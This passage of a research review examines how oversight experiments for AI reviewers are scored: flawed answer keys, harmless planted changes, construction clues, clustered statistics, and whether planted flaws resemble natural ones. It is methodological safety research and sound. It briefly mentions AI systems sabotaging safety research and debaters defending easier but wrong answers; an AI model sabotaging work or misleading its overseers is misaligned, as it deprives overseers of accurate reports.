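More demanding tests can also be wrong, so some of the 2,184 rejected fixes may be valid. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies and found that extra tests can catch missed faults but can also reject valid alternative fixes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, and others checked too little. Human reviewers considered insufficient checking the main problem in 9.4% of tasks; the figure was 4.1% in an AI-assisted review.

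Researchers often validate a test suite by confirming that it fails on the original bug and passes on the reference fix. Lu, Wang and colleagues (*SWEPatchTest*, 2026) note that a suite can pass both checks and still accept wrong fixes or reject right ones. They instead run each suite on many correct and incorrect fixes written by coding agents. Verifiers for other kinds of work need similar trials. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for hardware designs, an unaudited simulation made reviewers appear to have a blind spot.

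### Flaws that were already there

When a verifier accepts a wrong program, the experiment treats the program as correct and counts an overseer's rejection of it as a false alarm. The same thing happens in planted-flaw experiments when an overseer reports a flaw that the original work already had. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) used 30 pieces of work with 150 planted errors. It counted every other reported problem as a false alarm, even if the problem was a real error in the original work.

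Suppose researchers accept 1,000 programs as sound, but 100 of them have a natural flaw that nobody noticed. Two overseers review them:

| | Weaker overseer | Better overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 100 flawed programs | 50 | 95 |
| Flags on the 900 sound programs | 72 | 45 |
| True false-alarm rate | 8% | 5% |
| Measured false-alarm rate | 12.2% | 14% |

The better overseer catches almost twice as many flaws and raises fewer false alarms. But its false-alarm rate is higher according to the answer key, which counts all 95 of its correct objections as mistakes.

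With *h* for the share of supposedly sound programs that have an unrecorded flaw, *d* for the overseer's detection rate on those flaws and *f* for its true false-alarm rate:

measured false-alarm rate = (1 − *h*)*f* + *hd*

The measured false-alarm rate is too high by *h*(*d* − *f*), so the bias grows as the overseer improves. If an overseer flags programs at random, *d* equals *f* and the bias is zero. A perfect overseer would have a measured false-alarm rate of 10% in this example.

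Unrecorded flaws can also make the detection rate too high, unless the overseer has to say where the planted flaw is.

Correcting the key can change the results considerably. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) estimated what share of a model's rejections would be mistaken if 10% of programs had defects. The estimate was 59.2% with labels from an audited benchmark and 34.7% after further review of those labels. These figures imply that the ratio of the false-alarm rate to the detection rate fell from about 16% to about 6%. The programs were short, self-contained functions, and longer programs have more room for unnoticed flaws.

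Objections to accepted work are not always right, however. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI reviewer flagged 20 of 150 programs that had passed a hidden test suite. The researchers found no evidence that its flags picked out programs that behaved differently from the reference solution. They declined to call the flags true positives or false alarms, because a program can differ from the reference without being wrong, or match it on one input and still be wrong.

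The remedy is to have someone check the flags raised on supposedly sound work, preferably without knowing which overseer raised them. Researchers can also have several strong reviewers look for existing flaws and remove them before planting any, but an overseer better than all of those reviewers may still find flaws they missed.

### Planted changes that do no harm

Suppose a researcher tries to plant a flaw by changing `age >= 18` to `age > 17`. If the program stores ages as whole numbers, both conditions admit the same people. An overseer who accepts the program is right, but the answer key counts this as a missed flaw. Software testers call such a change an equivalent mutant.

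If 10 of 100 planted changes are harmless, an overseer who judges every program correctly will have a measured detection rate of 90%. An overseer who rejects any program with an unusual-looking line may score higher.

To check that every planted change is harmful, researchers can apply each one alone to the original program and look for an input on which the original gives the right result and the changed version gives a wrong one. If they applied five changes together and the program failed a test, they would know only that at least one of the five was harmful.

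Changes can also cancel each other out. If one reverses the sign of a discount and another subtracts the discount instead of adding it, the final price is still correct, although either change alone would make it wrong. Researchers should therefore test changes together as well as separately when the overseer will see several in one program.

Tuzikov similarly required the faulty and repaired software to behave measurably differently in repeated simulations before adding a defect to the benchmark. Tuzikov withdrew five of the 38 candidates, including some where the apparent difference came from the timing of the mission rather than the defect.

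A change that passes every test is harder to classify, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically on every input. Researchers could discard all such changes, but they would lose the silent defects, which are the most useful for testing an overseer. Yu and colleagues, who generate wrong fixes to improve test suites, have three language models judge whether each one is equivalent to the correct fix and take the majority verdict. This is practical, but the answer key again depends on judgment. A safer approach is to require whoever plants a flaw to supply an input that exposes it, and to keep that input out of the tests the overseer can run.

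### Clues left by the construction

Even if every label in the key is right, an overseer may be able to guess the answers from clues that researchers accidentally left when building the test. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found two such clues in their own benchmark, *CatchBench*, which tests methods of auditing AI agents.

One task is to read a list of the tools an agent is allowed to use and flag the ones the agent doesn't need. The lists come from six sources. In one source, the program that assembled the lists always put the needed tool first. A rule that approves the first tool and flags the rest therefore found all 510 unneeded tools in that source with no false alarms, without using the tools' names or functions.

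A language model also had an almost perfect F1 score of 0.99 on that source, but it scored between 0.36 and 0.74 on three sources that other models had labeled. It may have understood the tools in the first source, but it could have reached that score from their order alone.

For another task, Zhao and colleagues planted faults in records of real agent runs. These records link each step to the earlier steps it relied on. The researchers redirected some links so that an agent seemed to have used an out-of-date version of a file. These edits broke a pattern that the unedited records followed. A rule that checked only for the broken pattern identified the edits perfectly.

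They then changed a value in the record and recalculated the links, which removed that clue. They still don't count results on the new version as evidence, partly because nobody has yet confirmed by hand that the planted faults are real.

A rule like these is called a construction-only baseline. It uses what the researchers know about how they made the test, such as the order, length or formatting of the items, and ignores the substance of the work. If it does much better than chance, an overseer's high score on the same test is hard to interpret. A low baseline score is less informative, because it rules out only the clues someone thought to include.

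#### Labels that name the planted items

A test can give away its answers even more directly. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) tested AI code reviewers on eight files with planted defects. A separate language model, the scorer, judged whether each claim in a review was true. To test the scorer, Kwon mixed in invented claims, but the scorer could read their identifiers, which contained the word "SEED".

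Kwon repeated part of the test with meaningless identifiers and a shuffled order. The scorer rejected all 12 invented claims both times and kept all 35 real ones, so the identifiers do not explain its success.

Kwon later made a harder set by slightly altering true claims to make them false. The identifiers and order again revealed which claims were false, but Kwon noticed this before scoring and rebuilt the set. The scorer rejected all 12 false claims in the new version. However, six of them were assertions that the code was correct, so the scorer could have rejected them for their form without reading the code.

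#### Repeated runs on the same files

Kwon's main result did not hold up, for a reason unrelated to the labels. A reviewer that checked each file twice found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 of 24 for a reviewer that checked once. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions, gives a p-value of 0.017, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur only 1.7% of the time if the reviewers were equally good.

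But the test assumes 24 independent trials for each reviewer, and Kwon had only eight files, with three runs on each:

| File | Found with one pass | Found with two passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +3 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | +1 |
| 6 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +1 |
| 7 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +1 |
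| 8 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +2 |
| Total | 14 of 24 | 22 of 24 | +8 |

Three runs on the same file usually gave the same result, so the second and third added little information. Statisticians call such data clustered, and here each file is a cluster.

To correct for this, Kwon treated the file as the unit of comparison. If the reviewers were equally good, each difference in the last column would be as likely to favor one as the other. Kwon reversed the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counted how often the total was at least as far from zero as the real one. Three files show no difference, so their signs don't matter. The signs of the other five can be set in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and the total reaches +8 or −8 in only two of them, when all five files favor the same reviewer. The corrected p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

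A comparison with an outside reviewing tool changed even more, from 0.019 to 0.109. Kwon made four comparisons, which made a striking result more likely to occur by chance, and correcting for this was also enough by itself to remove both findings.

A second pass may still help, but eight files were too few to tell. As long as only five files show a difference, the p-value can't fall below 0.0625, however many times Kwon repeats the runs. If six files differed and all favored the same reviewer, the p-value would be 2/64, or about 0.03. Kwon estimates that a new experiment would need 12 to 25 files, depending on the effect size.

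The problem is common in planted-flaw experiments because good test cases are hard to make, so researchers reuse them. Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, report 71 silent-defect outcomes from 36 people but only six different defects.

### Errors in answers from experts

An answer key written by experts avoids some of these problems, but experts make mistakes too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with answers from the specialists who contributed them. The best AI agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of them.

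The researchers had initially marked several more of the agent's answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and the agent's answer was correct in each of these cases. After the final runs, they also found that two questions had not fully specified which conventions to use, so the answer key allows for the different choices the agents made.

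The one problem the agent failed used backward construction. The solver is given a curve and must find a differential equation that would produce it. Chandra and colleagues note that the author of such a question has information the solver lacks, and that the intended solution involves some play on the wording. None of the agents they tested solved it.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems on a larger scale. Physicists examined 308 apparent model errors on six benchmarks. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. One grading program gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) when the reference answer was √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

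On four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so these numbers do not mean that most of the questions were faulty. Faulty questions also make up a growing share of failures as models improve. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong reference answers, and the model never matches them. A model that solves 60% of the other 950 will fail 380 of them, so about 12% of its apparent errors come from wrong reference answers. If a later model solves 98%, it will fail only 19, and about 72% of its apparent errors will come from wrong reference answers.

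Researchers can look for many of the errors in a constructed answer key before the experiment begins, whereas an error in an expert's answer may go unnoticed until someone else solves the problem correctly.

### Checking the key before using it

Clean controls, which are copies of the test items without the planted flaw, are a useful check. They can be used to measure false alarms, and comparing them with the flawed versions shows exactly what changed. Kwon compared the flawed and clean files to recheck which reviews had found the defect, and all 72 verdicts stayed the same. One file had no clean copy, so Kwon could not confirm its answer and also reported results without that file.

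The verifier needs to be tested on both known-good and known-bad work. The good examples should include solutions that differ from the reference, and some of the bad ones should come from people trying to fool the verifier. Tuzikov's five genuine repairs are too few to prove much, because a verifier that wrongly rejected 45% of genuine repairs would still have about a 5% chance of accepting all five.

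Known-bad cases can also reveal a check that never fails. Tuzikov found that one of the benchmark's validation checks mathematically could not fail. In another incident, a broken connection caused every measurement to be recorded as zero for about a day. Two checks still passed because neither used the measurements.

Researchers should run a construction-only baseline on each source of test items separately. The rule that Zhao and colleagues found was perfect on only one source, so a combined score would have hidden the problem.

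Finally, someone has to review the items on which the overseer and the key disagree. In OpenAI's audit, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and formed their own opinions before reading the automated analysis, so that a persuasive but wrong argument was less likely to sway them. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of historical software bugs, uses an AI auditor for a similar job. The auditor tries to prove that each recorded bug is not real, and it must cite evidence and may not rely on the developers' description of the fix.

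If reviewers examine only the answers that the key marks wrong, their corrections can only raise the overseer's score. They should also check a sample of the answers marked right, in case the overseer and the key share a mistake. If reviewers can't settle an item, researchers can exclude it from the score. Researchers should report how many items they exclude, because the hardest ones are the most likely to be excluded.

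## Direct comparisons of planted and natural flaws

Researchers measure how often an overseer catches planted flaws because they want to know how often it would catch natural ones. Software engineers already assumed in the 1970s that the two rates were equal. In error seeding, a method credited to the computer scientist Harlan Mills, an engineer plants bugs in a program and gives it to testers who don't know where the bugs are. If the testers find 80% of the planted bugs, the engineer assumes they have also found 80% of the natural ones.

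If the engineer plants *S* bugs, and the testers find *s* of them along with *n* natural bugs, the estimated number of natural bugs in the program is:

estimated total = *nS* / *s*

If testers find 40 of 50 planted bugs and 12 natural bugs, the estimated total of natural bugs is 12 × 50 / 40 = 15, and the engineer concludes that three remain. But if the testers catch only 40% of natural bugs, the total is 30 and 18 remain. The engineer can't detect this mistake from the data, because the three counts are the same in both cases.

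Let *N* be the true number of natural bugs, *d*ₙ the detection rate for natural bugs and *d*ₚ the rate for planted ones. On average, *n* is *Nd*ₙ and *s* is *Sd*ₚ, so the estimate is *N* × *d*ₙ / *d*ₚ. It is too low if planted bugs are easier to catch than natural ones and too high if they are harder. An oversight experiment with planted flaws has the same weakness if readers take its detection rate as the rate for natural flaws.

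### Mutants, hand-planted faults and real faults

Software-testing researchers have compared the two rates, but their experiments used test suites to detect the flaws rather than people reading code. They often plant flaws with a tool that applies a simple rule, such as changing a plus sign to a minus sign, wherever the rule fits. Each change produces a separate faulty copy of the program, called a mutant. One program can yield thousands of mutants, and other researchers can repeat the procedure exactly.

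*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared mutants with real faults and hand-planted faults in eight programs. One program, Space, came from the European Space Agency and had 38 real faults found during testing and use. The other seven were much smaller and had 132 faults in total, which experienced engineers had planted by hand and tried to make realistic.

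The researchers made mutants of all eight programs by changing constants, replacing operators, reversing conditions and deleting statements. For each program, they then drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests and calculated the share of mutants and the share of other faults that each suite detected.

| | Average share of mutants detected | Average share of other faults detected |
|---|---|---|
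| Space (real faults) | 75% | 77% |
| Seven small programs (hand-planted faults) | 90% to 99% | 63% to 93% |

In Space, the test suites caught mutants and real faults at almost the same rate. In the small programs, they caught hand-planted faults less often than mutants, by an average of 22 percentage points. Andrews and colleagues conclude that mutants are a good substitute for real faults and that hand-planted faults are harder to detect than real ones.

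The second conclusion is less direct than the first, because no program had both real and hand-planted faults. Better tests for Space don't seem to explain the difference, since better tests should also have caught more mutants, and these caught fewer.

A more important qualification is that the people who built the collection of hand-planted faults threw out about 38% of the original faults because too many tests detected them, and another 18% because they were too hard to detect. This filtering is part of why the remaining faults were difficult, so the result doesn't show that engineers naturally plant difficult bugs. Andrews and colleagues point out that researchers could filter mutants the same way to get a difficult set.

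The researchers filtered the mutants too, leaving out every one that no test detected. This removed the harmless changes, along with any defects that the tests missed.

### Coupling

Even when the averages are equal, different tests may catch the two kinds of fault. One group of tests in a suite could catch three-quarters of the mutants, and another group three-quarters of the real faults. Improving the suite until it caught every mutant might then not help it catch more real faults.

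Researchers therefore ask whether real faults are coupled to mutants. Coupling means that any tests good enough to catch certain simple faults, such as mutants, will catch a more complicated fault as well.

For example, a shop offers free delivery if an order comes to at least $50 after any discount. The developer of its ordering program forgets to subtract the discount, and nobody notices because every test uses an order without one. A new test with $55 of goods and a $10 discount exposes the fault, because the program offers free delivery on a $45 order. The same test would catch a mutant that adds the discount instead of subtracting it. It would not catch a mutant that requires more than $50 instead of at least $50, because that change only affects orders of exactly $50 after the discount. The real fault is therefore coupled to the first mutant but not to the second.

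Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, checked whether tests that reveal real faults also catch more mutants, using 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they took the tests that had failed to reveal it and added one that did. They counted the fault as coupled if the larger suite caught at least one more mutant. This was true of 262 faults, or 73%.

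The researchers examined why no mutant matched the other 95. They judged that new or stronger rules could cover 32 of them, for example by swapping two inputs of the same type in a function call. They could think of no suitable rule for the remaining 63.

Part of the coupling comes from tests running more of the program. A test that reaches new code will probably catch some mutants there, whatever fault it was meant to catch. Among the added tests, 94% of those that reached new code caught additional mutants, compared with 59% of those that did not.

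Just and colleagues also found that test suites that detect more mutants tend to detect more real faults. This correlation was stronger than the one between real-fault detection and the share of the code that a suite runs. This supports using mutants to decide which of two test suites is better. Error seeding also requires suites to detect mutants and real faults at similar rates. A correlation doesn't guarantee this, because the best available suite might catch 80% of mutants but only 40% of real faults.

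Gay and Salahirad (2023), in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, used a stricter standard. They mutated only the lines that developers had changed to repair a real fault, and called a mutant strongly coupled if it made exactly the same tests fail for the same reasons as the real fault. Of 32,002 mutants, 9.9% met this standard, and 74 of the 144 faults (51%) had at least one strongly coupled mutant. In the Closure compiler, only 6 of 22 faults had one.

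The 73% and 51% figures measure different things. The first is the share of real faults for which a test that exposes the fault also catches some additional mutant, and the second is the share for which some mutant behaves almost the same as the fault under the tests. Both studies drew their faults from the same five Java programs, so they are not independent evidence about software in general.

Neither figure is much evidence about overseers who read code. A test only compares a program's behavior with the expected behavior, so the look of the faulty line doesn't affect the result. A reader, however, may notice that a line is odd or contradicts the code around it. Two flaws that make exactly the same tests fail could therefore differ greatly in how easily a reader spots them.

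### Natural bugs and mutants in the same hardware designs

*RTLReviewBench* compares natural bugs with mutants when the reviewers have to read the code. Its creator, Yasir Mahmud, collected 114 short designs in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each has a specification and two versions, one that passes a simulation test and one that fails. In 97 designs, the faulty version is a language model's failed attempt to meet the specification, so its bug is natural. In the other 17, an engineer planted the bug by hand.

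Twelve language models reviewed each version on its own, without running it. Together they missed 59 of 1,368 bugs (4%) and rejected 325 of 1,368 correct designs (24%).

For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a mutant, which is the correct version with one small change, such as a swapped operator. This let the same reviewers judge a model-written bug and a mutant against the same specification.

| | Model-written bugs | Mutants |
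|---|---|---|
| Bugs missed | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Correct versions rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |

The reviewers missed natural bugs about three times as often as mutants. Ten of the twelve models missed more natural bugs than mutants, one missed equal numbers, and one missed a single mutant and no natural bugs. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, accounts for nine of the 28 missed natural bugs and four of the nine missed mutants, but the difference remains without it, at 19 missed natural bugs and five missed mutants.

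False rejection hardly changed, which is unsurprising because the correct versions were identical in both halves of the comparison and reviewers never saw a correct version next to its faulty counterpart. The small difference is probably due to variation between runs.

Error seeding would have given misleading results here. If we count the 504 chances to catch a mutant as planted bugs, the reviewers found 495 of them, along with 476 natural bugs. The formula gives 476 × 504 / 495, or about 485 natural bugs in total, of which the reviewers would have missed nine. They actually missed 28. The estimated total is only 4% too low, but the estimated number of missed bugs, which matters more for safety, is about a third of the actual number.

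Mahmud suggests that a mutant is easier to catch because it changes one visible symbol, whereas a model-written bug sits in code that the model wrote to look right. The detection rate also depends on the mix of rules used to create the mutants. In the full set of 50 mutants, reviewers missed ten bugs, six of which came from one rule that swaps the two outcomes of a conditional expression. In 132 attempts, they missed none of the mutants that swapped a logical operator.

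#### How strong the evidence is

Mahmud reports that a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in 1,000. But that calculation treats the 504 pairs of verdicts as independent, when they come from only 42 designs and several models may miss the same difficult bug. Kwon's comparison of code reviewers had the same weakness. No single model's accuracy differed significantly between the two kinds of bug after Mahmud corrected for making 12 comparisons.

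Some reviewers also caught bugs mainly because they rejected so many designs, including correct ones. On the full set of 114 designs, GPT-4.1 mini missed 2.6% of the bugs but rejected 53.5% of the correct versions. When Mahmud had it explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, it rejected 18.4% of the correct versions but missed 14.0% of the bugs. A reviewer that rejects most designs will catch easy and difficult bugs alike, so including such reviewers may have made the gap between natural bugs and mutants look smaller than it is.

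The natural bugs came from Qwen2.5-Coder models, which are less capable than most of the reviewers. A stronger model's mistakes might be harder to notice, but this experiment can't show whether they are.

#### The audit of the simulation

The benchmark originally had 120 designs, and the reviewers appeared to miss 118 bugs. Mahmud then examined cases where the two versions behaved almost identically in the simulation, and found six designs whose "faulty" version was not faulty. Those six accounted for 59 of the 118 misses.

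In three of the designs, the code had the same logic as the correct version, but a short delay made the output change slightly too late for the simulation's check. In the other three, the mismatch came from how the simulator handles a circuit's startup. All 12 reviewers judged one of these designs to be correct, and all 12 were wrong according to the answer key.

These errors had also made reviewers seem to have a blind spot. Ten of the original bugs came from a model specially trained to write Verilog, and most reviewers seemed to miss 30% to 50% of them. Three of the ten were the designs with delays, so a reviewer that judged all ten correctly would have seemed to miss 30%. Nine of the 12 reviewers missed none of the seven genuine bugs.

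All six mislabeled designs were in the set of supposedly natural bugs, so leaving them in would have tended to exaggerate how much harder natural bugs are to catch. A comparison of planted and natural flaws needs an equally reliable answer key for both. Natural flaws are more likely to have the less reliable one, because nobody recorded them when they arose.

### Can people tell planted flaws from real ones?

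Other researchers check whether their planted flaws are realistic by showing them to programmers.

In *SWE-Synth*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) made bugs by deleting the body of a function or class from a working program and asking a language model to rewrite it from the surrounding code and documentation. They kept the new version if it failed at least one of the program's tests. In one case, the model forgot to handle invalid data, a mistake that people often make too.

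These bugs are somewhere between planted and natural. The researchers chose where a bug might appear and kept only the faulty results, but the model was trying to write correct code.

Eleven people with Python experience then labeled bugs as real or synthetic. The bugs were drawn from 200 real ones and 200 made by this method. Of the 377 answers, 55% were right, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The participants correctly labeled 65% of the real bugs but 45% of the synthetic ones.

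The participants could tell real and synthetic bugs apart slightly, if at all. They answered "real" 60% of the time. Random guessing at that rate would have been right about 60% of the real bugs and 40% of the synthetic ones, and the participants did about five points better on both. Their 45% accuracy on synthetic bugs therefore does not mean that those bugs looked more real than real ones.

In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 13,407 repairs that developers had made to real software and reversed them, so that each one turned correct code into faulty code. They then trained a small language model on these reversed repairs to add similar bugs to other programs. In a second version of the method, the trained model describes the change in words, and another model makes the change without being told that it will cause a bug.

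Three software engineers compared each planted bug with a real one from the same context and chose the one they thought they were more likely to see in real development. At least two of the three chose the planted bug in 55.9% of pairs for the first version and 61.2% for the second.

The engineers therefore found the planted bugs slightly more typical than the real ones, which is not quite the same as finding them realistic. Real bugs include some that few engineers would expect, so a method could do well on this question by producing only familiar kinds of mistake.

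### Looking alike and being equally hard to catch

In both studies, the participants knew they were looking at a bug. Pham and colleagues even showed them the repair and the error messages. An overseer doesn't know whether there is a bug or where to look.

A planted bug can be identical to a natural one and still be easier to find. If a researcher changes `age >= 18` to `age > 18` but leaves a comment that says "18 and over", a reviewer who sees the whole program can find the bug by noticing the contradiction. A programmer who had misunderstood the rule would probably have written a comment and a test that agreed with the mistake. Someone who saw only the faulty line and its repair could not tell the planted bug from the natural one.

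Chen and colleagues also measured how often four AI coding agents could repair the bugs. They planted bugs by several methods in the same files that contained the real bugs of SWE-Bench Verified:

| How the bug arose | Share of tasks that agents solved |
|---|---|
| Developers made it by mistake | 70% to 97% |
| A language model inserted it on request | 36% to 80% |
| A language model rewrote part of the program and got it wrong | 25% to 73% |
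| A model trained on reversed repairs inserted it | 32% to 48% |
| The trained model described it and another model inserted it | 17% to 37% |

The bugs that engineers found most typical were the hardest to repair. However, the table does not show how hard the bugs are to detect, because each agent received a description of the problem. A bug can be easier or harder to detect than to repair. For example, a bug that takes one character to repair can go unnoticed for years.

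The comparison with real bugs is also uncertain. SWE-Bench Verified is an old public collection, so the agents may have seen some of its repairs in training. Language models wrote the problem descriptions for the planted bugs, and these descriptions may have been less helpful than those for the real bugs. Even the bugs a model inserted on request were harder to repair than the real ones, which suggests part of the gap has little to do with the bugs themselves.

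Planted and natural flaws can also look different yet be equally hard to detect. Mutants are usually one-line changes, whereas real faults often affect several lines, but the test suites for Space caught both at almost the same rate. A realism rating can show that planted flaws are absurd, but it can't replace measuring how often overseers catch each kind.

### Who plants the flaw, and how

In the comparisons above, planted flaws were easier than natural ones in one experiment, about as hard in another and apparently harder in two. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers made and chose the flaws.

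*RTLReviewBench* used a mechanical rule to choose the change, regardless of whether a reader would notice it. The contractors who planted bugs for McAleese and colleagues tried to make them subtle, and people found those bugs harder to spot than the natural ones.

The choice of language model matters too. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) had three models each add bugs to correct programs, one line at a time, and kept the bugs that made the programs fail their tests. Nine models then tried to repair the programs, some of which contained up to four bugs.

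| Model that planted the bugs | Average share of bugs repaired |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.6% |

Bugs from one model were therefore much harder to repair than bugs from another, although the instructions were the same. These figures measure how well models repaired programs they knew were faulty. If detection varies as much, researchers could make the same overseer look considerably better or worse by changing the model that plants the flaws.

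The researchers had tried mutant-like changes early on and found them too easy, as leading models repaired at least 90% of the programs. They also note that the standard rules of two common mutation tools cover only 10 of the 23 kinds of mistake in their benchmark and do not, for example, produce misuse of an outside library.

Planted bugs can also be harder to repair when the planting model writes more code. When Pham and colleagues had a model rewrite single functions, an AI agent failed to repair 87% of the resulting bugs. The failure rate was 94% when the model rewrote whole classes, which group several functions together.

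#### Throwing out the easy flaws

Researchers often discard easy flaws so that a test can distinguish between good overseers. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* removed 1,838 of its 7,589 programs because at least seven of the nine models had repaired them perfectly. This lowered every model's share of repaired bugs by 4 to 7 percentage points.

Filtering planted flaws can even reverse the direction of the bias. Suppose a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each of 50 easy planted flaws and a 30% chance of catching each of 50 hard ones, so it catches 60% on average. If the same reviewer catches 50% of natural flaws, the planted flaws make it look better than it is. A filter that removes the easy flaws would lower its detection rate on planted flaws to 30%, making it look worse than it is.

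Now the researchers have the reviewer check every flaw twice and throw out those it catches both times. On average, 9.5 of the easy flaws and 45.5 of the hard ones survive:

(9.5 × 0.9 + 45.5 × 0.3) / 55 = 0.40

The average detection rate falls to 40%, and the planted flaws now make the reviewer look worse than it is. The researchers have only changed which flaws they count, without making any of them more subtle.

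No fixed correction can therefore convert a detection rate for planted flaws into one for natural flaws. A correction measured with mutants in circuit designs would not apply to bugs that contractors wrote, or even to the same set of mutants with the easy ones removed.

### Natural flaws that someone had already found

So far, natural flaws have served as the standard of comparison. But researchers can only include flaws that somebody has found, and these are probably easier to detect than the ones people have missed.

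Just and colleagues describe this selection in unusual detail. They began with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug repairs:

| Stage | Cases left |
|---|---|
| A developer marked the change as a bug repair | 1,179 |
| The old and new versions of the program could still be compiled | 836 |
| An existing test revealed the fault | 437 |
| The researchers could separate the repair from unrelated changes | 357 |

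The first stage excluded faults that no developer had noticed, and the third excluded faults that no test revealed. The 38 real faults in Space had also been found during testing or use. The results from Space therefore show that mutants resemble the faults people had found, but not whether they resemble the faults that were still hidden.

A hypothetical set of 1,000 natural flaws, half easy to find and half hard, shows how much this can matter. Developers and the overseer being tested each have an 80% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 20% chance of finding any given hard one.

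| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Overseer's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All natural flaws | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Flaws that developers have found | 400 | 100 | 68% |
| Flaws that developers have not found | 100 | 400 | 32% |

Testing the overseer on the known flaws would give a detection rate of 68%. But it would catch only 32% of the flaws that everyone else had missed, where its help would be most useful.

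The same selection can mislead researchers about how hard planted flaws are. Suppose the overseer caught 60% of a planted set. Those flaws would be easier than the average natural flaw, which it catches 50% of the time, but they would seem harder because it catches 68% of the natural flaws in the collection. This effect may partly explain the conclusion that hand-planted faults are harder than real ones, as well as the similar result in the CriticGPT experiments.

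Selection is less of a problem when a programmatic verifier finds the natural flaws, because it catches mistakes that a person might miss. Mahmud's natural bugs came from a process like this, so they could include bugs that no reader had spotted, but only if the simulation could reveal them.

For a fairer comparison, researchers could plant flaws in correct answers to the same tasks and keep only the planted and natural flaws that the same verifier detects. They would also need to filter both kinds in the same way, so if they removed planted flaws that were too easy, they would have to remove equally easy natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* comes close to this design, but its matched comparison covers only 42 circuits, all short, and one way of planting bugs. Even a much larger version would leave out flaws that the verifier can't detect, and those may be harder for overseers to find.

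## Does laboratory difficulty resemble the difficulty of superhuman work?

Even if researchers planted flaws that overseers caught as often as natural ones, all of those flaws would still come from work that some person or program could judge. Researchers want scalable oversight for work that nobody can judge that way. Whether laboratory results carry over to such work depends on what makes the laboratory task hard.

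### Seven sources of difficulty

An overseer can fail for reasons that have little to do with each other, and researchers can produce some of them more easily than others.

| Source of difficulty | Example | How researchers can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Judging a mathematics solution in 45 seconds | Set a time limit on any task |
| Withheld information | Answering questions about a story after reading part of it | Hide some of the material |
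| A subtle local error | A program with `age > 18` where it needs `age >= 18` | Plant a flaw, or collect mistakes that a verifier has caught |
| Sheer length | A program spread over hundreds of files | Generate a larger puzzle, or plant flaws in a larger program |
| Missing expertise | A person who can't program reviewing code | Choose overseers without the training |
| Missing concepts | An argument that uses an idea nobody has taught the overseer's profession | Only by approximation |
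| No agreed standard of success | Deciding which research project is most worthwhile | Not with a constructed answer key |

Researchers can know the right answer when the overseer doesn't because they have whatever would remove the overseer's difficulty. Depending on the task, this could be more time, the rest of a story the overseer has only half read, the location of a subtle error, more reviewers for a long program, or a specialist for a technical one.

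Difficulty that comes from a missing concept is harder to reproduce in the laboratory. A bookkeeper from 1500 could check every sum in a modern bank's accounts but could not judge whether the bank had priced its stock options sensibly, because nobody had yet worked out a theory of option prices. Planting a flaw can't put today's experts in that position, because whoever plants it has to understand the work well enough to know that the change breaks it.

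Researchers can approximate the situation by using a small language model to oversee a large one. But small models fail for many reasons at once, so researchers can't tell from a wrong verdict whether a missing concept caused it. The large model can also draw on explanations of the concept that people have already written, whereas a superhuman system might have to explain something that nobody has explained before.

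A debater might not be able to explain why its answer is right. Recchia and colleagues imagine a debater who has to name the most likely next word of an unfinished document. The debater may know the answer from many statistical patterns that it can't put into words. If another word is easier to defend, debate rewards the debater for defending that word instead. Logic puzzles and programs rarely pose this problem, because a critic can usually show that an answer is wrong by pointing to a condition it breaks or an input on which it fails.

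Recchia and colleagues also doubt that success carries over from tasks that are hard only because researchers limited the overseer's information. This doubt is strongest for time limits and hidden text, and weaker for subtle errors and great length, because superhuman work will presumably have both. An experiment with a subtle error in a long program therefore reproduces part of the real problem.

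### The checkability objection

The table's last row suggests a more general argument against constructed-answer tasks:

1. People need scalable oversight where no cheap check of the work exists.
2. Constructed-answer tasks have a cheap check, because otherwise researchers couldn't score them.
3. Tasks with a cheap check differ from tasks without one in ways that affect whether an oversight method works.
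4. So a method that works on constructed-answer tasks may fail where people need it.

#### Do people need oversight only where no check exists?

The most worrying cases do lack a check. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if no AI system sabotages safety research, it could fail because of systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had succeeded, whereas they would know they had failed if the research simply found no solution.

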